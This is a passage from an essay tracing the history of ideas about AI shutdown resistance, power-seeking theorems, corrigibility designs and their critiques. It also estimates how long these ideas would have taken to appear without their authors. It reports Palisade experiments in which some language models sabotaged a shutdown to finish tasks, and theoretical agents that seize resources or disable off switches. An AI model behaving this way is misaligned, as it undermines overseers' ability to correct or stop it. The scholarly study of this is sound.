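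Their solution has a different history. Russell had worked on inverse reinforcement learning since 1998, three years before Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, and Abbeel had used it in 2004 to teach machines from demonstrations. Dragan had studied how a robot can move so that people recognise its intention, a problem similar to choosing demonstrations for what they teach. In 2014 Alan Fern and others had modelled a digital assistant that infers its user's hidden goal and helps achieve it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite this model, and Fern spoke at the 2016 colloquium. A natural next step for this group was therefore a robot that is unsure of a human's goal and learns it from her behaviour.

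But the older work contained only part of the solution. In its original form, inverse reinforcement learning explains someone else's behaviour and does not address whether the observer should let that person switch it off. To address that, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to make the human's unknown goal the robot's own and treat a shutdown command as evidence about that goal. Yudkowsky had taken both steps in 2001, when he proposed that an AI should treat its goals as approximations and a programmer's objection as information.

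The Berkeley group could have heard of his proposal. *Superintelligence* describes it when discussing how an AI might learn values, and Russell had talked with Bostrom at length while Bostrom was writing the book. *Corrigibility*, which directly inspired the group, also raises the idea of an agent that is uncertain about its utility function, but rejects it.

Neither of the group's 2016 papers cites the 2001 text, but this is weak evidence that the group didn't know of it. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that some of the motivation for the CIRL paper could not have got through peer review in 2015, when many AI researchers still considered existential risk taboo. A design document self-published by the Singularity Institute would have been awkward to cite. Other researchers didn't connect the 2001 text to the group's work either. When Wängberg and colleagues listed the proposed solutions to corrigibility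 in 2017, they credited the use of uncertainty only to Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors.

The details of the argument are better evidence. The Berkeley papers use none of Yudkowsky's terms or examples. They frame the problem as a game, which he did not, and rely on a theorem about the value of information that was already in Russell's textbook. They don't mention his worry that an AI might come to value the programmer's approval for its own sake, which a careful reader of his proposal would probably have addressed.

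Hadfield-Menell and colleagues most likely inherited the problem and worked out the solution using ideas from their own field, which is the second of the four degrees of dependence. Yudkowsky's proposal may have reached them through Bostrom's book or in conversation and made the idea of an uncertain goal seem familiar, but even then the model and the proofs were their own. Otherwise, they rediscovered his idea fifteen years later by a different route.

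## Later proofs, objections and tests, 2016–2026

By 2016 the four ideas had spread through a small group of people who mostly knew each other's work. Later research could still confirm the ideas separately, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, and an experiment can contradict what the people running it expect. But a proof only shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, so if researchers take their assumptions from Omohundro or Bostrom, the proof doesn't show that those assumptions are true.

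### A universe of regions

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares set out to provide models that demonstrate Omohundro's thesis, so they knew the conclusion before they began. Benson-Tilsen worked at Berkeley and at MIRI, and Soares had co-written "Corrigibility" the year before. They hoped to answer critics who found the thesis absurd. One critic, Mark Waser, had argued that intelligent systems become ethical because cooperation is also a convergent goal. Another, Frank Tipler, had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave people alone.

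Their model divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent chooses an action in every region. Some actions need resources, such as energy or machines, and some produce them. Extra resources can add possible actions but never remove any. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region, adds up the values, and follows the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if it values every state of that region equally.

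Suppose the chess robot is indifferent to a farm. With the resources it has elsewhere, it can win 10 games. If it covers the farm with solar panels, which soon produce more energy than it took to build them, it can win 13. The robot loses nothing it values by taking the farm, so every optimal plan includes taking it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved this for any agent that is indifferent to a region, provided that taking the region's resources yields more than it uses up and makes a better outcome possible in other regions.

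The robot's slight concern for the farm doesn't protect it. If the difference between the farm's best and worst states is worth two games to the robot, the robot still takes the farm when doing so wins three more games. Only a larger difference could stop it.

They illustrated this with a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently destroys it and yields one unit of energy. It can spend a unit of energy to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about a region that contains 0, 0, 0, and is indifferent to a second region, where people live, that contains 1, 0, 1.

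| What the agent does | Its own region at the end | The people's region at the end | 1s in its own region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the people's region alone | One bit burnt, one turned to 1, one still 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Burns the people's region | 1, 1, 1 | All three bits burnt | 3 |

If the agent also wants 1s in the people's region, it will burn the 0 there or turn it into a 1. People who like the pattern 1, 0, 1 lose it either way. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concluded that an agent that values a region may still ruin it for the inhabitants by arranging it to suit the agent's own values.

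In the model, the agent trades with people as long as trade gains it more than force would, so Waser's objection holds for agents that are not much stronger than humanity. Abundant resources in space don't make the Earth safe, because an agent can take both. For his objection to hold, Tipler would have to show that stripping the Earth would use up more resources than it yields.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares said that the theorems were not difficult and would look trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. The assumptions already contain much of the conclusion. Resources can never harm the agent, and it cares only about how the regions end up. The agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model needs special arrangements to represent its death or self-improvement. It always finds the best plan, which no real system can do. The paper therefore restates one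 of Omohundro's drives more exactly, which is useful mainly because critics can now identify the assumption they reject.

### Counting reward functions

The best-known theorems are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, and four co-authors. The paper credits the hypothesis to Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell, quotes Bostrom's thesis, and repeats Minsky's Riemann example from Russell's textbook. It cites "Corrigibility" and "The Off-Switch Game" for the idea that an AI may resist deactivation. Some well-known AI researchers had replied that such fears come from imagining machines with human instincts, and Turner and his co-authors wanted to settle the matter with mathematics.

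They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward in each. The next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the agent as much reward as possible.

Suppose the chess robot has two options. One turns it off for good, and the other lets it settle in a chess club, a library or a park. It cares only about its average reward in the long run, so only the state it ends up in matters. Nobody knows its reward function, and each of the four end states gets a reward drawn independently from the same distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is best for three quarters of reward functions. If staying on could lead to 99 end states instead of three, it would be best for 99% of reward functions.

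The theorems published in 2021 count the ways to rearrange any given reward function among the states, so they don't require rewards to be drawn at random. If the four end states have rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, for example, there are 24 possible arrangements. The off state gets the 4 in six of them, and staying on is better in the other 18. More generally, if the options behind one action include a copy of the options behind another, with the states renamed, at least as many rearrangements favour the action with more options as favour the other. This result holds under certain conditions on which states the agent can reach.

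Turner and colleagues defined the power of a state as the reward an agent can expect to obtain from it, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, because the robot can get only that state's reward. Staying on has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. An action counts as power-seeking if it leads to states with more power. In this sense, a robot that stays on is seeking power even if it then just stays in the library.

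They also applied the result to the video game Pac-Man. A player caught by a ghost enters a "game over" state and stays there, while a living player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, though very few resemble the game's score.

The theorems apply to exactly optimal policies in environments with a finite number of states, where the agent can see which state it is in. Turner and his co-authors acknowledged that trained systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings, and that some reward functions are more likely than others because designers try to choose good ones. They conjectured but did not prove the claim most relevant to human safety, that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

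*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, removed the requirement of optimality. They considered procedures whose choices depend on an adjustable setting. In one example, the setting is a number from 1 to 6, and the procedure picks outcome A if the number is 1 and outcome B otherwise, so five of the six settings produce B. Although this procedure does not maximise anything, the theorem applies because changing the setting can redirect it from A to B. The theorem does not apply to a procedure that picks A at every setting, because such a procedure is not "retargetable".

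This relaxes an assumption that earlier authors shared, so it is more than a restatement. If a training process can produce agents with many different aims, and most of those aims require the agent to be on, most settings will produce agents that stay on. But someone still has to show that the settings designers use are typical of the possible ones.

Turner later became a harsh critic of the theorems. On 16 May 2023 he added a note to his forum post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what rewards do. The agent in the theorems wants reward and works out how to get it, but rewards in training change a system's inner workings, and the resulting system need not want reward. For example, a dog that got biscuits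 for sitting may end up fond of sitting, or of its trainer. Turner did not withdraw the mathematics, and he wrote that the 2022 paper treated reward more realistically.

Later theorems add less independent support than their number suggests. Thorstad points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that most of them extend the model of Turner and his co-authors, with Benson-Tilsen and Soares the exception. That leaves roughly two formal approaches, and both groups started from Omohundro's and Bostrom's claim.

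### Agents with random desires

Philosophers have been more sceptical. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumed for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent might have any desires, and asked what it would then choose. He imagined an agent called Sia and drew her desires at random, giving each possible way the world could turn out a value independent of the others.

Gallow began by separating two claims that Bostrom had joined. A billion dollars might be useful to Sia, but that doesn't imply that she will try to get it, since trying takes time and may fail. If her only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible, developing new technology would delay the milk. Gallow rejected the reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources with almost no downside, because a downside is something the agent doesn't want, and the reply therefore assumes something about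 desires that are supposed to be unknown.

He then proved that, for any two actions in a single decision, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. This holds even if one is to survive and the other is to switch herself off. With three or more actions, the probabilities can differ. Suppose two actions each lead to a definite outcome, and a third leads to one of two other outcomes, depending on a coin toss. If the values of the outcomes follow the same normal distribution, Sia chooses the coin toss about 30% of the time and each of the definite outcomes about 35%. The average of two random values is less likely to be extreme than a single value, so the coin toss is less often either the best or the worst option.

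This is a bias towards actions that leave less to chance. Gallow found two more, towards keeping one's present desires and towards choices that allow more choices later. He found no general bias towards the other four items on Bostrom's list: survival, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. His result is closer to Turner's than this apparent refutation of Bostrom suggests.

In the fork example, the chess robot is as likely to prefer being off to being in the club as the reverse, and the same is true of the library and the park. Yet it stays on three quarters of the time, because three of its four plans begin with staying on. So the first step can be strongly biased even when the robot is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans. Gallow's bias towards later choices is the same effect. Most random agents will seek survival or money if it opens up many more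 plans than the alternatives, but not otherwise.

When commenters made a similar point, Gallow replied that he was not at all confident what randomly chosen desires would favour in the case they described. He also distinguished "resolute" agents from "sophisticated" ones. A resolute agent chooses a complete plan at the start and keeps to it, so a long series of choices amounts to one large choice. A sophisticated agent predicts at each step what it will want to do later, and may not trust itself to carry out the best plan.

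Part of the disagreement is about what an agent can care about. Gallow noted that Turner and his co-authors, like Benson-Tilsen and Soares, describe the world too coarsely for an agent to care which action it takes. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to seize somebody's computer. With a fuller description, any available action is the best one for some possible set of desires.

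But this makes random desires a strange guide to real machines. Most of them would be preferences over arbitrary details, such as whether a particular leaf falls on a Tuesday. Designers want results, and people who want results usually value similar outcomes similarly. An agent that values every outcome in which it wins many games has a much more definite reason to stay on than Sia does. Gallow's paper is therefore a good answer to someone who claims to know nothing about an AI's goals, but a weaker answer to Omohundro, who assumed from the start that the machine wants to achieve something in the world.

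Another philosopher, Christian Tarsney, took up the same problem in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He also represented ignorance about an agent's goals by a random utility function, and counted a kind of option as a convergent goal if an agent with such a function is likely to choose it over the alternatives. He found some truth in the claim that agents seek power, but thought it might not predict much, because we often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing the agent's goals.

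### From useful goals to catastrophe

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals. He objects that people use this claim to support a much stronger one, that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

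Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a similar point about nation-states. A state may seek power without wanting to destroy every competitor, since it may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. They add that the exact force of convergence arguments is still under investigation.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares had allowed for such values. In their model, strong enough concern for a region can keep an agent from stripping it of resources. But the agent will still rearrange the region to suit its values, so people there are safe only if its values are close to theirs. The disagreement is about how likely designers are to produce such an agent. Thorstad considers the evidence that training can give systems the wrong goals, including an experiment in which an agent trained to open chests with keys began to collect keys for their own sake. He replies that this agent was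 very simple, and that systems trained on large amounts of human text understand much better what people want.

He illustrated this with an example of Russell's. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a system may describe the right action in conversation and still do something else when it has a task to finish. But it does show that a system can recognise a badly stated goal, as Yudkowsky had wanted in 2001.

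Thorstad also questions what Turner and his co-authors count in their theorems. Suppose designers replace the single off state with "Dreamland", a set of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave, such as counting sheep or counting goats. If Dreamland has nine states and staying on still offers three, three quarters of reward functions now favour Dreamland. Either this is an easy way to make AI safe, or a sensible agent would see that all nine states are much the same, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

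This is a serious problem for the counting argument, but it doesn't affect the older argument from means to ends. A chess robot avoids Dreamland because it can't win games there, however many kinds of animal it could count. That conclusion follows from the robot's goal and doesn't require counting reward functions. The theorems were meant to avoid assumptions about goals, and Thorstad's example suggests that they don't succeed.

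His last objection is that counting the rearranged reward functions that favour resisting shutdown does not show how often training produces one. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a man who prefers robbery, but that doesn't mean the first man nearly became a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making the first man any more dangerous.

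Turner and his co-authors had partly anticipated this when they wrote that designers usually try to specify good rewards. How often designers fail is an empirical question that no one can answer from these theorems. In an earlier working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad had questioned what such theorems, including Benson-Tilsen and Soares's, show about existential risk.

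Other philosophers dispute particular steps. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. It argues that being rational about means requires only taking the means to the goals one has. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't neglecting any goal it has. On this view, a chess robot that lets its operators turn it into a draughts robot makes no mistake at any time, because it pursues chess until the change and draughts afterwards.

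An advocate of expected utility would answer that the robot chooses before the change, when its goal is still to win chess games and it can predict that it will win fewer if it agrees. Whether agreeing would be irrational matters less than whether a machine that selects actions by their predicted results would agree. Gallow's analysis also supports goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that this objection attacks. The critics therefore agree that Bostrom claimed too much, but disagree about which part of his list to give up.

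In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. On one account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to come about, but this requires a baseline for comparison. Disabling the off switch might improve the chess robot's prospects compared with doing nothing, but worsen them compared with asking the operators for another hour.

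The critics have ties to one another and to the people they criticise. Gallow thanks Sharadin and Simon Goldstein, who has written with Cappelen and Hawthorne. He also presented his work at a conference of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common. Most of the critics take their statement of the thesis from Bostrom, but they reject some of his conclusions, which suggests that not everyone who learned the argument in this circle simply accepted it.

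### Preferences with gaps

In most of the work described so far, the agent has complete preferences, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher whom Gallow also thanks, proposed in 2024 training agents without complete preferences. Such an agent would have preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time.

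A small improvement to one option doesn't create a preference, as in the earlier case of the robot that had no preference between chess and draughts. If the robot has no preference between playing five games before a noon shutdown and ten before an evening one, it will still have no preference when an eleventh game is added to the longer day.

Suppose the operators may switch the robot off at noon, and will otherwise leave it on until evening. Disabling the switch takes as long as one game and makes a noon shutdown very unlikely.

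| First action | Chance of shutdown at noon | Games won if shutdown is at noon | Games won if shutdown is in the evening | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 0.40 | 5 | 10 | 8.00 |
| Disables the switch | 0.01 | 4 | 9 | 8.95 |

A robot that maximises its average number of games disables the switch. Thornley's robot considers days that end at noon separately from days that end in the evening, and compares its options within each group. Disabling the switch loses it a game in both cases, so it leaves the switch alone. Disabling the switch would make a long day more likely, but this doesn't affect its choice because it has no preference for a long day.

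The robot can still be an excellent chess player, since for any given length of day it prefers to win more games. It also estimates the probability of a shutdown accurately, and no designer has to calculate a compensating reward. But it would dismantle the switch for parts if doing so won it an extra game whether the day ended at noon or in the evening. Thornley and his colleagues have trained small agents in simple grid worlds to behave roughly as he intended, but this is far from showing that the method would work on an advanced system.

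Thornley took the shutdown problem from Soares and his co-authors rather than discovering it independently. His work still bears on the question of independence, because it shows how much the earlier arguments depend on a shared assumption that a capable agent has no gaps in its preferences. If a capable agent can have such gaps, resistance to shutdown results from one way of building capable agents, not from capability itself. Omohundro might reply that a self-improving agent would fill the gaps to avoid exploitation, but that argument has the weaknesses discussed earlier.

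### Language models and shutdown

Until recently, nobody could test these predictions on a system that understood what an off switch was. In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested them on language models. They gave each model a series of easy mathematics problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for another problem would shut the computer down. They recorded how often the model interfered with the shutdown to continue.

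In an early round of 100 runs per model, the instructions told the models to allow the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 interfered with it in 7 runs, codex-mini in 12 and o4-mini in 1. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI allowed it every time. The OpenAI models interfered more often when the instructions did not mention allowing a shutdown. Later tests included newer models, and the highest interference rate under any conditions was 97%.

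The wording made a large difference. Models interfered less when the instruction to allow shutdown was clear and emphatic, and more when the message suggested they would never run again. They were less likely to obey the instruction when it appeared among the developer's standing instructions than when it came from the user, even though developers generally intend their own instructions to take priority.

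Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed a more benign explanation, that the instructions were ambiguous. The models had been told to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown, but not which instruction took priority. Their written reasoning was mostly about completing the task. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda added a sentence stating that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering with it. The Palisade researchers accepted that ambiguity explained some of the behaviour, but not all of it, because some models still interfered in Palisade's own tests with clearer instructions.

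Omohundro's chess robot also resists shutdown only for the sake of its task, so a concern with finishing the task is consistent with his argument. But the robot's goal is fixed, and a further instruction from its operators would not make it comply. Models that comply once told which instruction takes priority look more like assistants that misjudged what their users wanted. The result fits the off-switch game about as well as it fits the basic AI drives, since in that game a robot that is too confident about what its human wants also ignores the switch.

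Language models learn from enormous collections of text, which probably include Omohundro's chess robot, Bostrom's paperclips, and many stories about computers that refuse to be turned off. A model that resists shutdown may therefore be repeating what people wrote about such machines. If so, the experiment belongs to the same lineage and is not an independent discovery in Merton's sense.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether training texts about AI affect how models behave. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied how much the texts discussed AI that behaves well or badly. Adding artificial documents about misaligned AI made the models behave noticeably worse. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training to make the models more helpful and safe weakened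 these effects but did not remove them.

This is good evidence that predictions about AI can help cause the behaviour they predict, because the researchers controlled the models' training data. It doesn't show that such predictions influenced the shutdown tests. The models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, the researchers deliberately increased the number of documents, and their scores measured misalignment in general. Rewards for completing tasks during later training could also make a model keep working despite a shutdown message, even if its training data contained nothing about AI.

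An experiment could separate these explanations by removing discussions of AI from the training texts, then training the model to complete long tasks. If the model resisted shutdown more when shutdown would leave more of the task unfinished, and stopped resisting when a replacement could finish the work equally well, its behaviour would match the instrumental argument and would be hard to explain as imitation. Yudkowsky described the replacement case in 2001, and few stories about rebellious computers include it.

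## How much later the ideas would have come without their authors

Counterfactual delay is how much later a result would have appeared if its author had not produced it. Nobody can observe it directly, but it can be roughly judged from cases where people reached the same result separately. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) reports that Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray. If Bell had worked on something else, the telephone would have arrived almost as soon. An invention that nobody else was working on might have arrived decades later without its inventor.

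### The evidence from science at large

William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, sociologists at Columbia University, made the best-known early attempt to collect parallel discoveries. They searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for examples from between 1420 and 1901 (Kelly 2010, *Convergence*), and their 1922 paper listed 148. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on a single inventor, according to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* The Psychologist, a British magazine, illustrates the reasoning with Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan, who patented electric lamps in the same year. A sociologist can argue that without either man, people would still have had the lamp under a different name.

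A list of multiple discoveries is a poor guide to how often they happen, because it leaves out everything that only one person discovered. It may also count loosely similar results as the same. Ogburn and Thomas reported five claimants to the steamboat and at least six to the electric railway, but these men did not all build the same machine. *Multiple Discovery* (2026) applies the term to people who express "a similar theory, form, model, or invention", and almost any two inventions are similar in some respect.

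How broadly an idea is described matters just as much for the AI results, because a vaguer description gives the idea more discoverers and can make it seem inevitable. Many people before 2001 thought that machines might escape human control. Far fewer thought that machines with different final goals would share instrumental ones, and the exact correction term in "Corrigibility" has one known source.

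Merton noted that scientists, historians, lawyers, anthropologists and others had repeatedly drawn attention to multiples for a century and a half, so his subject had occurred to many people too. He went further than Ogburn and Thomas by treating singletons as the cases that need a special explanation. But his hypothesis that every discovery is in principle a multiple doesn't limit how long it might take someone else to make the same discovery. Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity fit the hypothesis, even though decades passed before several scientists rediscovered them.

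The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton looked to chance for an explanation. In a chance model, many people try to make a discovery and each has a small probability of success. The number who succeed then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. If the average is one discoverer for each discovery that is ready to be made, the formula gives these proportions:

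| People who make the discovery | Share of possible discoveries |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| One | 37% |
| Two | 18% |
| Three or more | 8% |

This model produces many multiples, but 58% of the discoveries that anybody makes still have only one discoverer. A Poisson distribution with an average of one has three pairs for every triple, so if a list has about that ratio, the model also gives a rough estimate of how many single discoveries the list leaves out. The estimate depends on the assumption that every discovery is equally easy to make.

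More recent researchers have tried to count all the work in a field, including the singletons. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* brings together several of these studies: a survey by Hagstrom, a study of proteins by Hill and Stein, one of evolutionary medicine by Painter and colleagues, and one of patents by Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds.

| Field | How the researchers found multiples | How common they were |
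|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology | Asked 1,947 academics in 1966 whether somebody had anticipated their current project | 1.2% said yes, which implies about 2.5% over a whole project |
| Structural biology, 1999–2017 | Compared protein models that teams had submitted to a databank, usually in confidence, before publication | 2.9% of proteins |
| Evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Looked for important new technical words that several papers introduced in the same year | 197 of 3,488 words, or 5.6%, including repeats by the same author |
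| US patents, 1998–2014 | Counted official disputes over who had invented something first | 1,329 disputes against 6.3 million patents, or 0.02% |

Clancy regards 2–3% as a plausible figure for academic papers and treats it as the chance each year that someone else will publish a given idea. At 2% a year, the chance that nobody does so for twenty years is 0.98^20, or 67%. At 3%, it is 54%. On these assumptions, if an author gives up on a paper, its idea will more likely than not still be unpublished twenty years later.

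But important ideas attract more people. The most popular group of related proteins in Hill and Stein's main data received almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. If the yearly chance of discovery is 10%, the chance of a twenty-year gap falls to 12%. Clancy therefore thinks the main trunk of science is robust. He thinks the most fragile ideas are those that turn out to matter but do not look important beforehand, because few people work on them.

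In 2001 and 2007, hardly anyone outside a few small groups saw a research topic in the prediction that goal-seeking machines will resist shutdown. By 2016, the idea had the support of a bestselling book and several million dollars in grants. If each paper had not been written, the chance of someone else publishing its idea in any given year might reasonably be put at 2–3% for the early papers, which means an average wait of 33 to 50 years, and at 10% or more for the later ones. These estimates rest on analogies with other sciences, since nobody has measured the rates for AI alignment.

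### Fifteen years of arrivals

One could also try to estimate the rate from the AI papers. The four founding papers appeared in the fifteen years between Yudkowsky's general claim in June 2001 and the off-switch game in 2016. If they were independent discoveries of one idea, made at a constant rate, there was one every 3.75 years on average. Without a given author, the expected wait for the next person to discover the idea would then be 3.75 years.

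The estimate changes if fewer of the papers were independent.

| Independent arrivals in 15 years | Average wait | 95% interval for the average wait | Chance that nobody arrives within ten years, at the average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 3.75 years | About 1.5 to 14 years | 7% |
| Two | 7.5 years | About 2 to 62 years | 26% |
| One | 15 years | About 3 to 590 years | 51% |

The intervals contain every average wait that would not make the observed count very surprising. For example, if the true average were 590 years, there would be only a 2.5% chance of even one arrival in fifteen years. If it were about 3 years, there would be only a 2.5% chance of one or none. A single arrival is compatible with any average in between, so we can't tell from the data whether an idea was about to appear anyway or might have taken centuries.

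If nobody arrived at the ideas independently after 2001, the calculation gives a lower limit on the average wait but no upper limit. With an average wait of 5 years, there would be only a 5% chance of going fifteen years without an independent discovery, so the true average is probably longer than 5 years.

The estimate of 3.75 years doesn't describe any of the ideas, even though it looks the most precise. Two of the papers predict resistance to shutdown and the other two study ways to prevent it, so the off-switch game is not a rediscovery of instrumental convergence.

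The only candidates for an independent discovery of the prediction after 2001 are Omohundro and Bostrom. Bostrom knew Omohundro's papers, so there was at most one such discovery, and none if Omohundro had learned the conclusion from Yudkowsky's circle. Pooling the two design papers would not help estimate the delay either, because each gave its own answer.

The estimated wait also depends on the window chosen. If the window starts with Turing's radio talk in 1951, Yudkowsky and Omohundro account for at most two arrivals of the general claim in 65 years, or one every 32.5 years on average. But the rate was probably rising as more people worked on AI. If it began at one arrival per 15 years and doubled every five years, the median wait would be 6.4 years, compared with 10.4 years if the rate had stayed constant.

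Counting independent papers also misses people who would have made a discovery if somebody else had not published it first. Clancy points out that researchers capable of rediscovering a result usually hear about it and move on. Anyone who read Omohundro's paper in 2008 could no longer reach its conclusion independently in 2010. The count may therefore understate the true rate of discovery.

*Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries* is a 2024 LessWrong discussion about which discoveries nobody else was close to making. One participant observed that such cases are hard to verify unless people ignored the discovery for a long time, as they did with Mendel's work. The closest parallel here is Yudkowsky's 2001 proposal for an AI that is uncertain of its goals. If the Berkeley group reached this idea without his help, the rediscovery took fifteen years. If he did help, the gap doesn't show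 how long a rediscovery would have taken.

### Removing one author or the whole circle

Besides independent discoverers, colleagues who already knew the idea could replace a missing author by writing it up, perhaps quickly. But colleagues who learned the idea from the author would not have it without the author. A participant in the 2024 discussion made this point about general relativity. Gunnar Nordström and David Hilbert were the only people who came close to Einstein, and arguably they did so because his work in progress had influenced them.

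A group of discoverers may also depend on something they all share. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, traces the simultaneous discovery of energy conservation to advances in science, a general concern about engines, and *Naturphilosophie*, a school of thought especially influential in German-speaking countries. Without this shared background, all the discoverers might have been delayed, even if the absence of any one of them might have made little difference.

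The closest historical evidence on losing a whole circle of researchers comes from periods when scientists could not communicate. Clancy reports that during the First World War, the share of citations to work from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics drifted further apart each year. During the Cold War, Andrei Kolmogorov built a school of probability in Moscow that had no equivalent in the United States, and American mathematicians did far less in its subfields than their numbers would suggest. Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer, while Soviet scientists had done a great deal of work on such problems.

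These cases suggest that the absence of a school can leave a gap for decades, even when there are plenty of capable people elsewhere. They don't show that the gap is always serious. Renewed contact had no clear effect on the quality of mathematics as a whole, perhaps because both sides had already found the most important ideas.

For AI alignment, the circle is Yudkowsky, Omohundro, Bostrom, Shulman, Armstrong and the people around the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. Russell's group at Berkeley was in contact with them, but its members had their own careers and methods, so removing the circle leaves the group in place. The delays below are judgements based on the documentary record, and the calculation above is far too imprecise to confirm them.

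| Result | Judged delay without its main author or authors | Judged delay without the whole circle |
|---|---|---|
| Basic AI drives | None for the general claim; 2 to 5 years for an equally persuasive paper | 5 to 20 years |
| Instrumental convergence thesis | None for the general claim; 1 to 3 years for a careful philosophical version | 5 to 20 years, since it is the same claim |
| Corrigibility | 1 to 3 years | 5 to 15 years for the general problem; perhaps never for the exact conditions |
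| Off-switch game | 1 to 5 years | 3 to 10 years |

Without Omohundro, the general claim would still have been in print since 2001, though only in three pages of a long document that few academics read. He contributed a separate, readable argument that mainstream researchers could take seriously. Bostrom had already described the paperclip machine and Shulman was working on related questions, so one of them would probably have written something similar within a few years. The theorem about exploitation might have taken longer, but later authors did not need it.

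Without the whole circle, Minsky's Riemann example would remain, and Russell and Norvig could still have put it in their textbook. A reader would only have to notice that most other goals would lead to the same behavior as seeking a mathematical proof. Nobody is known to have taken that step in print in the half-century between Turing's broadcast and *Creating Friendly AI*, though it seems a small one. The upper estimate of twenty years assumes that experiments would eventually have led researchers to ask the question. By 2025, researchers had seen some AI agents interfere with a shutdown so that they could finish a task, and anyone who saw that would have looked for an explanation.

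Without Bostrom, the ideas in his thesis would have come only a little later. Chalmers had already brought Omohundro's papers to philosophers' attention in 2010, and someone else could have qualified their claims as Bostrom did. His book *Superintelligence* would have been harder to replace. Russell talked with him at length while he was writing it, and Soares's and Hadfield-Menell's groups both drew on it. Losing the book might have delayed the later papers more than losing his article.

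"Corrigibility" had four authors, and people at MIRI were discussing the concept before it had a name. Without Soares or Fallenstein, the others could probably have published it within a year or two. They would have lacked the compensating term without Armstrong, and much of the earlier thinking about cooperative safeguards without Yudkowsky.

If the entire circle had not existed, engineers would still have run into part of the problem, since a robot that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid the people who interrupt it. They would probably have treated this as a fault in training and might never have written down five conditions on a utility function. Work on corrigibility still has links to MIRI. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose corrigibility as the basis for reliable AI models, and Max Harms works at MIRI. We would expect such links if few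 outsiders would have found the problem on their own, but also if MIRI simply hires people who are interested in it.

Of these results, the off-switch game depended least on the circle for its solution. The Berkeley group already had inverse reinforcement learning, and without Hadfield-Menell another of Russell's students might have written the model. But the group took the shutdown problem from Soares and colleagues. Russell's sceptical audiences might have led him to the problem anyway, although they were responding to a concern that Omohundro and Bostrom had helped him form.

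The delays could also add up. A participant in the 2024 discussion imagined a series of important discoveries that people have to make in order, each worth a billion dollars a year. Making one of them a year earlier would bring all the later ones forward too, so the gain would be a billion dollars every year. The AI results partly fit this model, because each design paper started from the prediction. If the prediction had come five years later, the design papers might have been delayed by a similar time. Their delay would have been shorter if growing interest in AI had brought more people to the subject in the meantime.

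### How much the field owed to a few people

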